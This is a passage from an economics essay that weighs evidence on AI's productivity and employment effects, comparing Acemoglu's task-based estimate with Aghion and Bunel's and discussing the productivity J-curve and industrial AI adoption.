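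When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work measure to their payroll data, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell only from 18 points to 15. They think their results differ from Lambert and Schindler's because the latter use data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. Both findings could also be correct, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues count employed young people while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires.

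The timing of the decline in junior hiring doesn't settle whether AI caused it. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, dates the decline to early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler date it to late 2022. The earlier date would count against AI as the original cause. But the gap in the payroll data grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, years after the shift to remote work. That growth is easier to explain with AI, which keeps improving and spreading.

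Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish data allow a more direct test because they identify which employers encouraged chatbot use. Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in the early-career share of employment. The test would not detect any firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. It also ends before the latest widening of the gap in the American data. AI probably explains little of the decline up to 2024 and may explain more of what has happened since.

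### Graduates and employers' plans

Unemployment figures for graduates fit a weak job market better than a sudden collapse. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper on how companies adapt to AI, cites data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that put unemployment among recent American graduates at 5.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The bank counted another 42 percent as underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree.

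*Class of 2026*, an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, finds that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees. The institute takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause, because young people without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because some exposed jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist, don't require a degree, and in the ADP data, employment also declined in exposed occupations that few graduates enter.

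Lambert and Schindler cite research by Natalia Emanuel and co-authors, who estimate that remote work accounts for 64 percent of the increase in unemployment among young graduates since 2019.

Executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* perceived only limited effects on employment, according to Humlum and Vestergaard. *The Capability Transfer* cites a survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which firms first planned to hire 2.4 percent fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring planned to hire 5.6 percent more. Such plans reflect the whole economy and can change quickly, so they are weak evidence about AI, but they don't suggest that employers expect to do without graduates soon.

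### Why jobs and productivity can diverge

Premise 1 therefore holds for employment as a whole, with some doubt about young workers. But a small effect on employment doesn't imply a small effect on productivity, because when workers become more productive, employment can fall, rise or stay the same, depending on how much more customers buy as the price drops.

Suppose AI lets each worker in an industry produce 10 percent more, and competition passes the saving on to customers. If A is output per worker and e is the price elasticity of demand (roughly, the percentage increase in sales when the price falls by 1 percent), then sales grow in proportion to A^e. The number of workers needed is sales divided by output per worker, so employment changes in proportion to

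A^(e − 1).

For the same productivity gain, employment falls by about 5 percent if e = 0.5, doesn't change if e = 1, and rises by 10 percent if e = 2.

A productivity boom can happen without reducing a country's total employment, which depends mostly on how many people want to work and on the state of the business cycle. American output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since 1947, or about fivefold in total, and far more people have jobs now than then.

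Automation can also eliminate many jobs while raising productivity only slightly. Daron Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that is just good enough to replace workers but hardly better or cheaper than they are. For example, an insurance office might employ 100 clerks at $50,000 a year each. If software takes over the work of ten of them for $45,000 a year per clerk replaced, ten people lose their jobs and the office processes as many claims as before, but its annual costs fall only from $5 million to $4.95 million, or 1 percent.

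Labour productivity would exaggerate this gain. Output per clerk rises by 11 percent, because 90 people now process the claims that used to take 100. TFP, which also counts the software as an input, rises by only about 1 percent. If the other ten clerks stay unemployed, the country loses the work they could have done and gains very little in return.

Wages are a somewhat better indicator of productivity than headcount, since a worker who produces much more can usually negotiate higher pay or find an employer who offers it. The Danish results therefore make it unlikely that AI users had very large productivity gains up to 2024. But gains can also go to owners as profit or to customers as lower prices. Lower prices benefit AI users and non-users alike, so comparing the two groups' pay would not reveal gains passed on to customers.

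The small employment effects measured so far count most clearly against the claim that AI is already replacing human labour on a large scale. Many models of explosive growth depend on such replacement, because output can then keep growing without more workers. Payroll records would probably show this replacement soon after it started, but they are of little use for predicting it.

A larger employment effect wouldn't show that fast growth had begun, either. Suppose AI caused the whole shortfall among young workers in the ADP data, up to 1.2 percent of jobs, and did their work for 20 percent less than they would have cost. If those workers earned average wages, employers would save about 0.24 percent of their wage bill. Young workers earn less than average, so the saving would be smaller.

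## Acemoglu's estimate and others made with the same formula

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent in ten years. He multiplies a share of work by a cost saving, as in the example of the young workers. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and get 6.8 percent.

Both figures are calculated from lists of tasks, cost comparisons and experiments with individual workers, mostly from 2023 and early 2024. They are not extrapolated from measured national productivity, so the formula would give the same results if American productivity growth had doubled or halved since then.

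### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes in technology, the percentage gain in TFP equals the sum of the cost savings on all tasks, each weighted by the task's share of GDP. If s is a task's share of GDP and c is the percentage fall in its cost, then

TFP gain ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃ + …

When AI affects only some tasks, this simplifies to

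TFP gain ≈ GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving on them.

Suppose that reviewing contracts takes up 2 percent of an economy's resources and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper. Doing the same reviews now leaves 0.2 percent of the economy's resources free for other work. If that work is worth what it costs, total output rises by 0.2 percent.

In a real economy, clients would also order more reviews at the lower price, some lawyers would change jobs, and other prices would shift. The theorem leaves out these adjustments because, in a competitive economy, the last hour of work is worth the same in every use before the change; otherwise someone would already have profited from moving it. Moving a few hours between tasks therefore hardly changes total output. The extra gain from these adjustments grows roughly with the square of the saving, so halving the saving cuts this gain to about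 a quarter.

Acemoglu's numbers are small enough for the approximation to work. Its error depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In a standard model with a 14.4 percent saving on 4.6 percent of tasks, the exact gain is 0.67 percent if tasks cannot replace one another (an elasticity of zero). It is 0.69 percent at the elasticity of 0.5 that Acemoglu considers realistic, and 0.77 percent at an elasticity of 2. The approximation gets worse as savings grow or spread to more tasks, which matters for forecasts about much more capable AI.

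The theorem applies whether AI takes over a task or helps a worker do it faster, so Acemoglu can use it even though his data on tasks don't cleanly separate the two.

### From 20 percent of tasks to 0.66 percent

Acemoglu multiplies four inputs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066.

The 20 percent is the share of work exposed to AI, based on data from Tyna Eloundou and co-authors. They took descriptions of 19,265 tasks from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and used the language model GPT-4 to rate how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if its score is above 50 percent, then adds up the exposed work, weighting each occupation by its share of total wages.

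Acemoglu may have set exposure too low by misreading the scores. Alexander Arnon explains in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, that Eloundou and her co-authors sorted tasks into five categories and gave them evenly spaced scores. The middle category got a score of 0.5 but covers tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent. Acemoglu took the score to mean 50 percent and left the category out, so he counts a task as exposed only if AI could do at least 90 percent of it. Arnon includes the middle category and gets an exposure of 40 percent. Changing only this input would double Acemoglu's estimate to about 1.3 percent, though the average saving might be lower on tasks that need more human work.

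The 23 percent is the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably give to AI. Maja Svanberg and co-authors estimated it for computer vision, software that interprets images, by comparing the cost of such systems with their benefits. Acemoglu applies their result to all AI because he has no other source, and he concedes that this is "not an innocuous step". The profitable share could be higher for language models, because one chatbot subscription can serve many tasks, while a company that wants a vision system for one task may have to pay to build and train it. Multiplying 20 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of tasks.

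The 27 percent is the average saving in labour costs, from two experiments.

- Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave office professionals writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases and short reports. Those with access to ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster, and their work got higher marks for quality.
- Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors studied a company that gave some of its customer service staff an AI assistant. Staff who had it resolved customers' problems about 14 percent faster on average. The top fifth of workers did not improve at all.

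The formula gives a TFP gain of about 0.34 percent using the customer service result alone, and about 0.98 percent using the writing result alone, rather than the average of the two. A third experiment, by Sida Peng and co-authors, found that programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot built a simple web server 55.8 percent faster. Acemoglu leaves it out of the main estimate because the task was unusually well defined and the tool had been trained on a lot of similar code. Including it raises the estimate to 0.89 percent.

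The last input is wages' share of total costs, which is about 53.5 percent in the industries concerned, weighted by exposure. Cutting labour costs by 27 percent therefore cuts total costs by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 14.4 percent by 4.6 percent gives the 0.66 percent.

The result is small because few tasks are affected, not because AI saves little on each one. If AI cut costs by 14.4 percent on every task, the formula would give a TFP gain of 14.4 percent, about 15 years of ordinary American TFP growth. Acemoglu's estimate therefore supports premise 2, that the technology offers little, only if AI is unprofitable for more than 95 percent of work.

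### Tasks that are hard to learn

Acemoglu then lowers the estimate, because the experiments tested AI on work that suits it. He calls a task easy to learn if success is easy to observe and depends in a simple way on what one does. Examples are boiling an egg and checking the identity of someone locked out of a computer system. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard to learn, because many past events may have contributed to the cough and there is no large record of correct diagnoses and cures. AI would have to learn mainly by imitating doctors, without data on which ones were right, so it would tend to perform about as well as the average doctor.

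To sort the 4,089 exposed tasks, Acemoglu's research assistant first labelled verbs and types of work by hand ("draft" and "count" as easy, "diagnose" and "advise" as hard). They also labelled a random sample of 500 tasks and trained a program to classify the rest. About 73 percent of the exposed work came out as easy. Nobody had measured AI's savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed 7 percent of labour costs, half the saving in the customer service study. That is 3.7 percent of total cost, and the TFP gain becomes

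0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053,

or 0.53 percent (the rounded inputs shown here give 0.52).

The guess of 7 percent makes little difference. The result would be 0.48 percent if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, and would return to 0.66 percent if it saved as much on them as on easy ones. AI's performance on hard tasks matters much more for the 80 percent of work that Acemoglu doesn't count as exposed.

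### From TFP to GDP

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms respond to higher productivity by investing in more equipment. If the capital stock grows in step with output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income, which is 0.57 for private business. TFP gains of 0.66 and 0.53 percent then imply GDP gains of 1.16 and 0.93 percent, respectively. In Acemoglu's more detailed model, where automation encourages extra investment, the GDP gains are 1.56 and 1.4 percent. He warns that the extra investment comes out of consumption, so the larger figures don't mean that consumers are better off.

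Acemoglu's estimate includes both a TFP gain of about half a percent and a GDP gain of about 1.5 percent. Journalists sometimes quote one figure and sometimes the other, which can make him seem to have tripled his forecast.

### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu counts the gains from AI taking over tasks that people do now and from AI helping people do their tasks faster. He leaves out three other ways AI could raise productivity.

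One effect Acemoglu omits is the improvement of tasks that machines already do, such as automated inventory control. He says generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software automated, and he cites a negative correlation that Eloundou and her co-authors found between exposure to AI and exposure to robots. This is a weak reason for the omission because their data describe work that people do. The data contain little about tasks that machines took over long ago, and can't show how much AI would improve them. Acemoglu himself lists IT security and quality control as examples of automated tasks that AI could improve.

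He also omits gains from new tasks and products, although he thinks they could be larger than the savings on existing tasks. He gives three reasons: the exposure data don't cover new tasks, the AI industry is concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, and good new tasks may require new institutions and regulations. The first reason is about measurement, while the other two are forecasts of what companies and governments will do. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) write that AI's potential to enable new tasks and extend human judgment is as transformative as its capacity to automate, and "currently underexploited". The low estimate therefore partly reflects Acemoglu's pessimism about the industry's priorities.

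Acemoglu also estimates the harm that some new tasks could do, using a study of college students by Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors. On average, users in the study would pay $53 a month to keep using Instagram or TikTok while others use it, but they would also pay $19 a month for everyone in their network, themselves included, to leave. Acemoglu therefore assumes 36 cents of harm for every dollar of revenue from such activities. If harmful uses of AI added 2 percent to GDP, they would lower welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of GDP. He calls this calculation very speculative, and his 0.66 percent estimate doesn't include it. But he offers no matching estimate for beneficial new tasks, which makes the paper's overall picture more pessimistic than its main formula.

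The third omission is AI's use in scientific discovery. Acemoglu mentions AI's advances in predicting protein structures and finding new crystals, but thinks large-scale advances of this kind are unlikely within ten years. He does not estimate their probability. This omission matters most for later growth, because faster research could raise the growth rate itself, while cheaper office work raises only the level of output.

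Acemoglu calls 0.66 percent an upper bound. He points out that few American firms had invested in AI by 2019, that reorganising around a new technology is slow and costly, and that some exposed tasks are hard to learn. These are good reasons to expect smaller gains from the two channels he counts, but they don't limit the gains from the channels he leaves out. The figure is therefore not an upper bound on AI's total effect.

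### Whether he assumes no progress in AI

A common objection is that Acemoglu treats AI as though it had stopped improving. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) apply this objection to the 23 percent figure, which comes from Svanberg. They read it as the share of vision tasks that are profitable to automate at current costs, so using it for the next decade means assuming that AI gets no cheaper.

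The objection is only partly right, because Eloundou and her co-authors rated tasks with future improvements in mind, including software that developers had yet to build around language models. The 20 percent figure therefore allows for some progress, although Acemoglu leaves out their broadest measure because he considers it too speculative.

Acemoglu describes the 23 percent as the share that will be profitable within ten years. But he also says that his main estimate excludes Svanberg's projections of falling costs, so Aghion and Bunel's reading fits his calculation better than his own description does. In a separate calculation that includes those projections, he finds that if the cost of computer vision falls by 10 percent a year, the profitable share rises to 30 percent, the affected share of GDP to about 6 percent and the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent. He doesn't combine this higher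 share with the programming experiment, but doing so would give a TFP gain of about 1.2 percent.

Both papers cite an estimate that computing gets 22 percent cheaper each year, but they draw different conclusions from it. Aghion and Bunel use that rate to calculate a profitable share of about 50 percent after ten years. Acemoglu replies that firms must pay for programming and data as well as chips. He is right that total costs should fall more slowly than computing costs, but it is unclear by how much.

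The figure of 27 percent savings doesn't allow for any progress in AI. The writing experiment used a version of ChatGPT from 2022, and Acemoglu applies its result to a decade of later systems, whose abilities may differ greatly. Walsh reports in *A new look at the economics of AI* that Acemoglu thinks his estimate would rise considerably only if AI affected a larger share of tasks or became better at discoveries such as new drugs and materials. AI companies are working towards both.

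### His position in 2026

Acemoglu has kept his forecast. Lichtenberg reported that in June 2026 he expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade and a GDP gain of 1 to 1.5 percent. In July he defended the forecast in his essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, written for the first issue of The Humanist Review. Microsoft AI publishes the magazine, according to Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade*. Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* reports that he still expects AI to take over about 5 percent of what people do, but calls this "no more than a guesstimate".

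He now justifies the 5 percent differently. In the paper, AI affects only about a quarter of exposed tasks because using it for the rest would be unprofitable. In the essay, according to Inc. Russia, he bases the quarter on how slowly electricity and computers spread. The number is almost the same, but the implications differ. If AI is unprofitable for the other three quarters, people will keep doing those tasks until it becomes cheaper or better, whereas if adoption is merely slow, AI will keep spreading after the ten years are over. Once it reached all the exposed tasks, the same formula would give a TFP gain of about 2.9 percent. That is still modest, but this version of the argument contradicts premise 2, since it attributes the small effects partly to gains taking time.

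In the essay Acemoglu concedes that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. He still thinks his forecast is on track, because few applications are both easy for firms to introduce and able to change how they produce. Reliability is one obstacle. He has dictated with the speech recognition program Dragon since 1997. A recent version had a claimed accuracy of 99 percent, but he has to reread every email because the remaining errors can change the meaning of a sentence. Huxiu, which published a Chinese translation of the essay, also reports his point that gains from AI haven't appeared in the productivity statistics. He cites those statistics in support of the forecast, though he didn't use them to make it.

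The usage data fit Acemoglu's forecast less well. He expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, but by mid-2025 American workers were already using generative AI in 5.7 percent of their working hours. The two numbers measure different things, because using a chatbot during an hour of work doesn't mean that AI does that hour's work profitably. Still, 4.6 percent looks low for a whole decade. If the executives in the international survey are right about their past and expected gains, output per worker will have risen by about 1.7 percent after six years, more than Acemoglu's main GDP estimate of 1.16 percent implies for ten years.

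Acemoglu's estimate is compatible with AI being important, and he agrees that it is "potentially very important and transformative" in an exchange that Gans republished in October (*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, 2026).

### How Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists the two papers' inputs side by side. The last column below adds what Acemoglu's result would be if he changed only that input.

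| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

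On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for nearly half of the tenfold gap, the profitable share for a third and the savings for about a sixth. The labour share hardly matters. Aghion and Bunel say they took it from Acemoglu, and a labour share of 57 percent does reproduce the 0.71 percent estimate in his earlier draft.

Aghion and Bunel's most questionable choice is their 60 percent figure for exposure to AI. They cite two studies that examined tasks and found exposure near 20 percent, but their main estimate uses a third, which examined the abilities that jobs require and found exposure of around 60 percent in the United States. That figure is a share of jobs, and they assume that the share of GDP is similar. It also uses a broad definition of exposure, which includes work that AI helps with only slightly. They multiply it by savings from experiments on tasks that suited AI well, which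 probably overstates the total.

They have a better case for higher savings. By their reading, the gain at the customer service company was 14 percent in the first month but settled at roughly 25 percent after three months. Averaging 25 percent with the results for writing and programming gives 40 percent. Acemoglu treats the 14 percent as the average effect, which is reasonable for what the company gained during the study but may understate what experienced users gain over ten years. The 40 percent depends heavily on the programming experiment, and without it the average would be about 33 percent.

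The gap narrows considerably if both estimates use an intermediate figure for exposure. With Arnon's 40 percent, Acemoglu's other inputs give 1.3 percent over ten years and Aghion and Bunel's give 4.6 percent. Most of the remaining disagreement is over how many exposed tasks firms will find it profitable to give to AI, which no one has measured for language models.

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI adds between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to yearly TFP growth across the values they consider plausible, and they write that this range illustrates "first and foremost, the uncertainty" in such estimates. They regard their main figure of 0.68 points as a possible lower bound because it leaves out AI's help in producing new ideas. But they warn that a few dominant technology companies could hold growth back by keeping out competitors, which the formula also ignores.

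Aghion and Bunel also forecast AI's effect without the formula. They estimate that productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points a year if AI repeated the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it repeated that of digital technology in the United States. These numbers do come from aggregate productivity, but for earlier technologies, so they depend on whether AI's effect resembles theirs. Cunningham (2025) lists forecasts of AI's effect on growth and gives Aghion and Bunel's as 0.68 to 1.3 points, a range that combines results from the two methods.

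### Other estimates

Most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity add up savings on tasks in a similar way, which Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting". The results depend so much on the inputs that forecasts of AI's effect on yearly labour productivity growth range from 0.12 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 3.5 (the consulting firm McKinsey). The table compares the TFP forecasts that use or build on Acemoglu's formula.

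| Forecast | Addition to yearly TFP growth (percentage points) | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.53% to 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton | 0.2 at its peak in 2032 | 1.5% by 2035 |
| OECD, 2024 version | 0.25 to 0.6 | about 2.5% to 6% |
| OECD, later version | 0.3 to 0.9 | about 3% to 9% |
| Aghion and Bunel, main estimate | 0.68 | 6.8% |

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) present the OECD estimates in *Miracle or Myth?*. They first combine gains on individual tasks with exposure and likely adoption rates, then add up the effects using a model of many industries that buy from one another. This lets them account for differences between industries that a single average hides. The Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) quotes the abstract of their later version in *奇跡か伝説か?*. In that version, they follow Acemoglu for the first step and raise the range to 0.3 to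 0.9 points. They describe AI's effect on aggregate productivity as still "debated". The two versions are easy to confuse because the 2024 abstract also contains a range of 0.4 to 0.9 points, but for labour productivity.

Arnon keeps Acemoglu's 23 percent but uses his own exposure figure of 40 percent, so AI affects just under 10 percent of GDP at first. He expects this share to grow to about 15 percent over two decades, as exposed industries expand and automation becomes profitable for more tasks. He also assumes that labour cost savings will rise from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, but his estimate of the total gain still reaches only 3.7 percent by 2075. Once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable, growth settles 0.04 percentage points above its old rate, because faster-growing industries then make up more of the economy.

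Arnon writes that "considerable caution is required" with these projections. They don't account for changes in product quality, new products and tasks, or AI's effect on innovation. Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out the last two, so the agreement between the two forecasts on modest gains is little evidence about growth from these sources.

The International Monetary Fund's best-known figure, that AI will affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide, measures exposure and is not a growth forecast. Estimating the effect on output would also require knowing how many of the tasks in those jobs AI can do profitably and how much it saves.

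Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast of an extra 1.5 points a year is now mainly of historical interest. The bank also expected AI to raise global GDP by 7 percent. McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add 1.5 to 3.4 points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies. Acemoglu wrote his paper partly to ask whether effects this large were plausible.

The same formula can produce much larger results with larger inputs. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI affects 50 percent of tasks, is adopted in 60 percent of the cases in which people perform them, and more than doubles productivity in those cases. The MIT Stone Center reports that this scenario gives a cumulative TFP gain of 13.4 percent by 2030, or an average of 2.1 points a year for six years.

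National statistics could eventually help choose between some of these forecasts. An extra 0.68 percentage points of yearly TFP growth would add about 1.2 points to labour productivity growth if capital kept pace. That increase should stand out within about four years even if growth normally varies by a whole point, though it would take longer if the gains built up gradually. Arnon puts AI's contribution in 2025 at 0.01 points and expects it to be about twenty times as large in the early 2030s, so the small effects measured so far fit his forecast.

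## Whether gains are delayed

According to Premise 2, the effects are small because of the technology itself, not because firms need time to make use of it. The history of electricity and computers gives some reason to doubt this. Both spread for decades before productivity growth picked up, and many economists expect the same of AI.

### Computers and electric factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists still call this the Solow paradox. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson note in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that he said this roughly two decades into the information technology era.

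In the data these three economists use, American TFP growth sped up in the mid-1990s, averaging 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, then slowed to 0.40 percent a year from 2005 to 2017. If computers caused the whole difference between those two rates, they raised output by about 13 percent over ten years. That is a large increase in the level of output, but the higher growth rate did not last.

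In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David looked for an explanation in the electrification of factories, which also took a long time to raise productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, regardless of the order of the work, and the building had to be strong enough to support the shafts.

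When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one big motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production, build lighter, single-story factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But they had to redesign the factory first, and few wanted to do that while the old one still worked.

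Productivity in American manufacturing sped up markedly only after the First World War. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this to a new kind of factory that needed less fixed capital and raised output per worker. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, productivity in the whole economy grew by less than 1.5 percent a year for 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, then twice as fast for a decade from 1915. Steam's effect on productivity took nearly 50 years to show up in the statistics.

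David made the comparison before the upturn of the 1990s, which counts in favour of his explanation because he didn't tailor it to that upturn. But in a longer version of the essay (David 1989), he warned that the analogy would have many limitations if taken very literally. David and Wright also reject a purely technological account of the 1920s and find that electrification went differently in Britain. If the delay depended on the country as well as the technology, nobody can work out AI's delay from electricity's.

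### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson add that part of such a delay may be a measurement error. When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count it as investment, which is part of output. But when employees spend time redesigning processes and training one another, statisticians count their hours as an input and mostly record no output, although the firm has gained a valuable asset. Measured TFP is therefore too low while firms are building up these hidden assets, and too high later, when the assets help produce goods and statisticians see more output from what look like the same inputs.

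An example with invented numbers shows both errors. A firm's 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year. In year 1, ten of them stop producing and reorganise the work around AI. The reorganisation costs $1 million in lost output, then adds $250,000 a year to output for five years, enough to repay the cost with about 8 percent interest.

| | Before | Year 1 | Years 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
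| Goods produced ($ million) | 10 | 9 | 10.25 |
| Hidden investment ($ million) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution of the hidden asset ($ million) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Measured TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 90 | 102.5 |
| TFP with the hidden asset counted | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Measured TFP first falls by 10 percent and then rises to 2.5 percent above its starting level, while true TFP never changes. The firm earned only a normal return on its investment, so a J-curve in the statistics doesn't show that a technology is very productive. A technology is very productive only if the reorganisation is worth much more than it cost.

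For the whole economy, the error in a given year is

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = a × (growth of hidden capital) − b × (growth of hidden investment),

where a is hidden capital's share of income and b is hidden investment's share of output. When investment grows much faster than the stock of capital, measured growth is too low. When both grow steadily at the same rate, the error roughly disappears, however large the investment is. This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost no error from research and development, on which firms have spent heavily for decades.

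*The Productivity J-Curve* uses share prices to estimate the size of the hidden assets. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the excess may reflect know-how and better processes. Earlier work by Brynjolfsson and others had found about $12 of market value for every dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of $4. The published version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) concludes that TFP was 15.9 percent higher by the end of 2017 than the official figures showed, because of hidden investment connected with computers and software. A weakness of the method is that a high share price can also reflect monopoly profits or a bubble.

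The correction doesn't explain why growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 version, it makes the slowdown larger (1.68 points instead of 1.23) because it adds more to growth before 2004 than after. They judged AI's effect on measured productivity at the time to be small but growing.

Unmeasured investment could hide a percentage point of growth for a year or two during a rush to adopt AI, but it can't hide several points for long. To lower measured growth by one point, firms would have to increase this investment by 1 percent of GDP, or about $300 billion, within a year. Most of that would be working time. With labour earning 57 percent of income, every full-time worker in the country would have to spend about 40 more minutes per week on it. To hide a point of growth again the next year, firms would have to add another 40 minutes.

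### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), including Brynjolfsson, looked for the J-curve in individual businesses. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey plant managers about their use of AI in 2021, and analysed answers from about 28,500 plants. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and on to 2021. The AI they studied predates ChatGPT and includes cameras that find defects, self-guided vehicles and software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance.

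In 2021, plants that used more AI were less productive than otherwise similar plants. One standard deviation more AI use, roughly a typical difference between plants, was associated with 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity (TFP). Firms that took up more AI between 2012 and 2017 also became less productive relative to other firms over those years, by about 2 percent. Well-run firms tend to adopt new technology first, so one would have expected AI use to be associated with higher productivity.

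McElheran and colleagues also report a far larger loss of 44 percent. To isolate the effect of AI, they compare plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. They assume that this answer affects productivity only through the use of AI. Plants without the barrier used slightly more AI (0.08 standard deviations) and had about 6 percent lower labour productivity. The method attributes the whole productivity difference to this small difference in AI use, which multiplies the productivity difference by twelve. If managers of productive plants are simply more aware of what they lack, the resulting error is also multiplied by twelve. Several checks support the assumption, and McElheran and colleagues apply the 44 percent to only about 3 percent of the plants in the sample. The estimates of 1 to 2 percent are a better guide to the typical loss.

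The losses don't seem to be only a measurement problem. Plants that adopted AI accumulated half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, as one would expect if the new systems disrupted production. Losses were largest at plants at least 25 years old. Many of these plants dropped management routines that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers, and McElheran and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about half of the older plants' loss.

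The evidence for a recovery is weaker. From 2017 to 2021, firms with one standard deviation more AI at the start grew faster than others:

| Change from 2017 to 2021 | Extra growth over the four years |
|---|---|
| Employment | 0.8% |
| Sales | 0.5% |
| Sales per worker | 0.3% |

The gain in sales per worker is about a sixth of the earlier 2 percent loss in productivity. The two measures differ, and some firms may have begun to recover before 2017, but the figures don't show that the average adopter had a net gain. They also include only firms that survived until 2021, so they probably make the recovery look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues say their data don't show when the returns turn positive.

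Younger firms did better. The estimates imply an extra 2 percent in sales per worker for the youngest firms, about 1 percent for five-year-old firms and 0.3 percent for 25-year-old firms. Firms that aimed to grow through new products and markets also lost less at first. This fits the history of factory electrification, in which factories could use electric motors better in new buildings than in old ones.

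The study makes a short-run loss from AI believable, which weakens premise 2. It is unclear how far the study applies to chatbots, because a camera system can stop a production line, whereas an office worker can throw away a chatbot's poor draft. Generative AI may therefore cause smaller losses at first, and perhaps less reorganisation.

### How far firms have got

Few American firms have had time to go through such a process with generative AI. The share of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey rose from 18 to 22 percent within eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. The survey of executives in four countries found a share of 69 percent. The gap is no doubt partly because the Census survey counts a shop with three employees the same as a carmaker. Use within firms was still light in mid-2025, at under 6 percent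 of working hours.

Some firms may have good reasons not to use AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, report that 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021, and that the barriers managers named most often were cost (43 percent) and the lack of a suitable use (28 percent). A manager who correctly sees no use for AI isn't delaying a gain, so the part of low adoption that comes from such decisions supports premise 2. But these managers were judging the AI of 2021, and some may not have found the uses yet.

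Furman's three groups of firms (light users, experimenters who lose productivity, and the tenth or so that gain a lot) look like three stages of a J-curve. As an invented example, suppose all firms are the same size, and 70 percent have gained no productivity, 20 percent have lost 1 percent and 10 percent have gained 5 percent. The average gain is 0.3 percent, the same figure that executives reported. If every firm eventually did as well as the leaders, the average would rise to 5 percent without any improvement in AI.

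That calculation is probably too favourable to the delay hypothesis, because data from a single point in time don't show that firms move from one group to the next. The leaders may be software companies and call centres whose work suits AI unusually well, and the losers may give up. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same firms for several years, as McElheran and colleagues did with manufacturers.

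### Whether AI should spread faster than electricity

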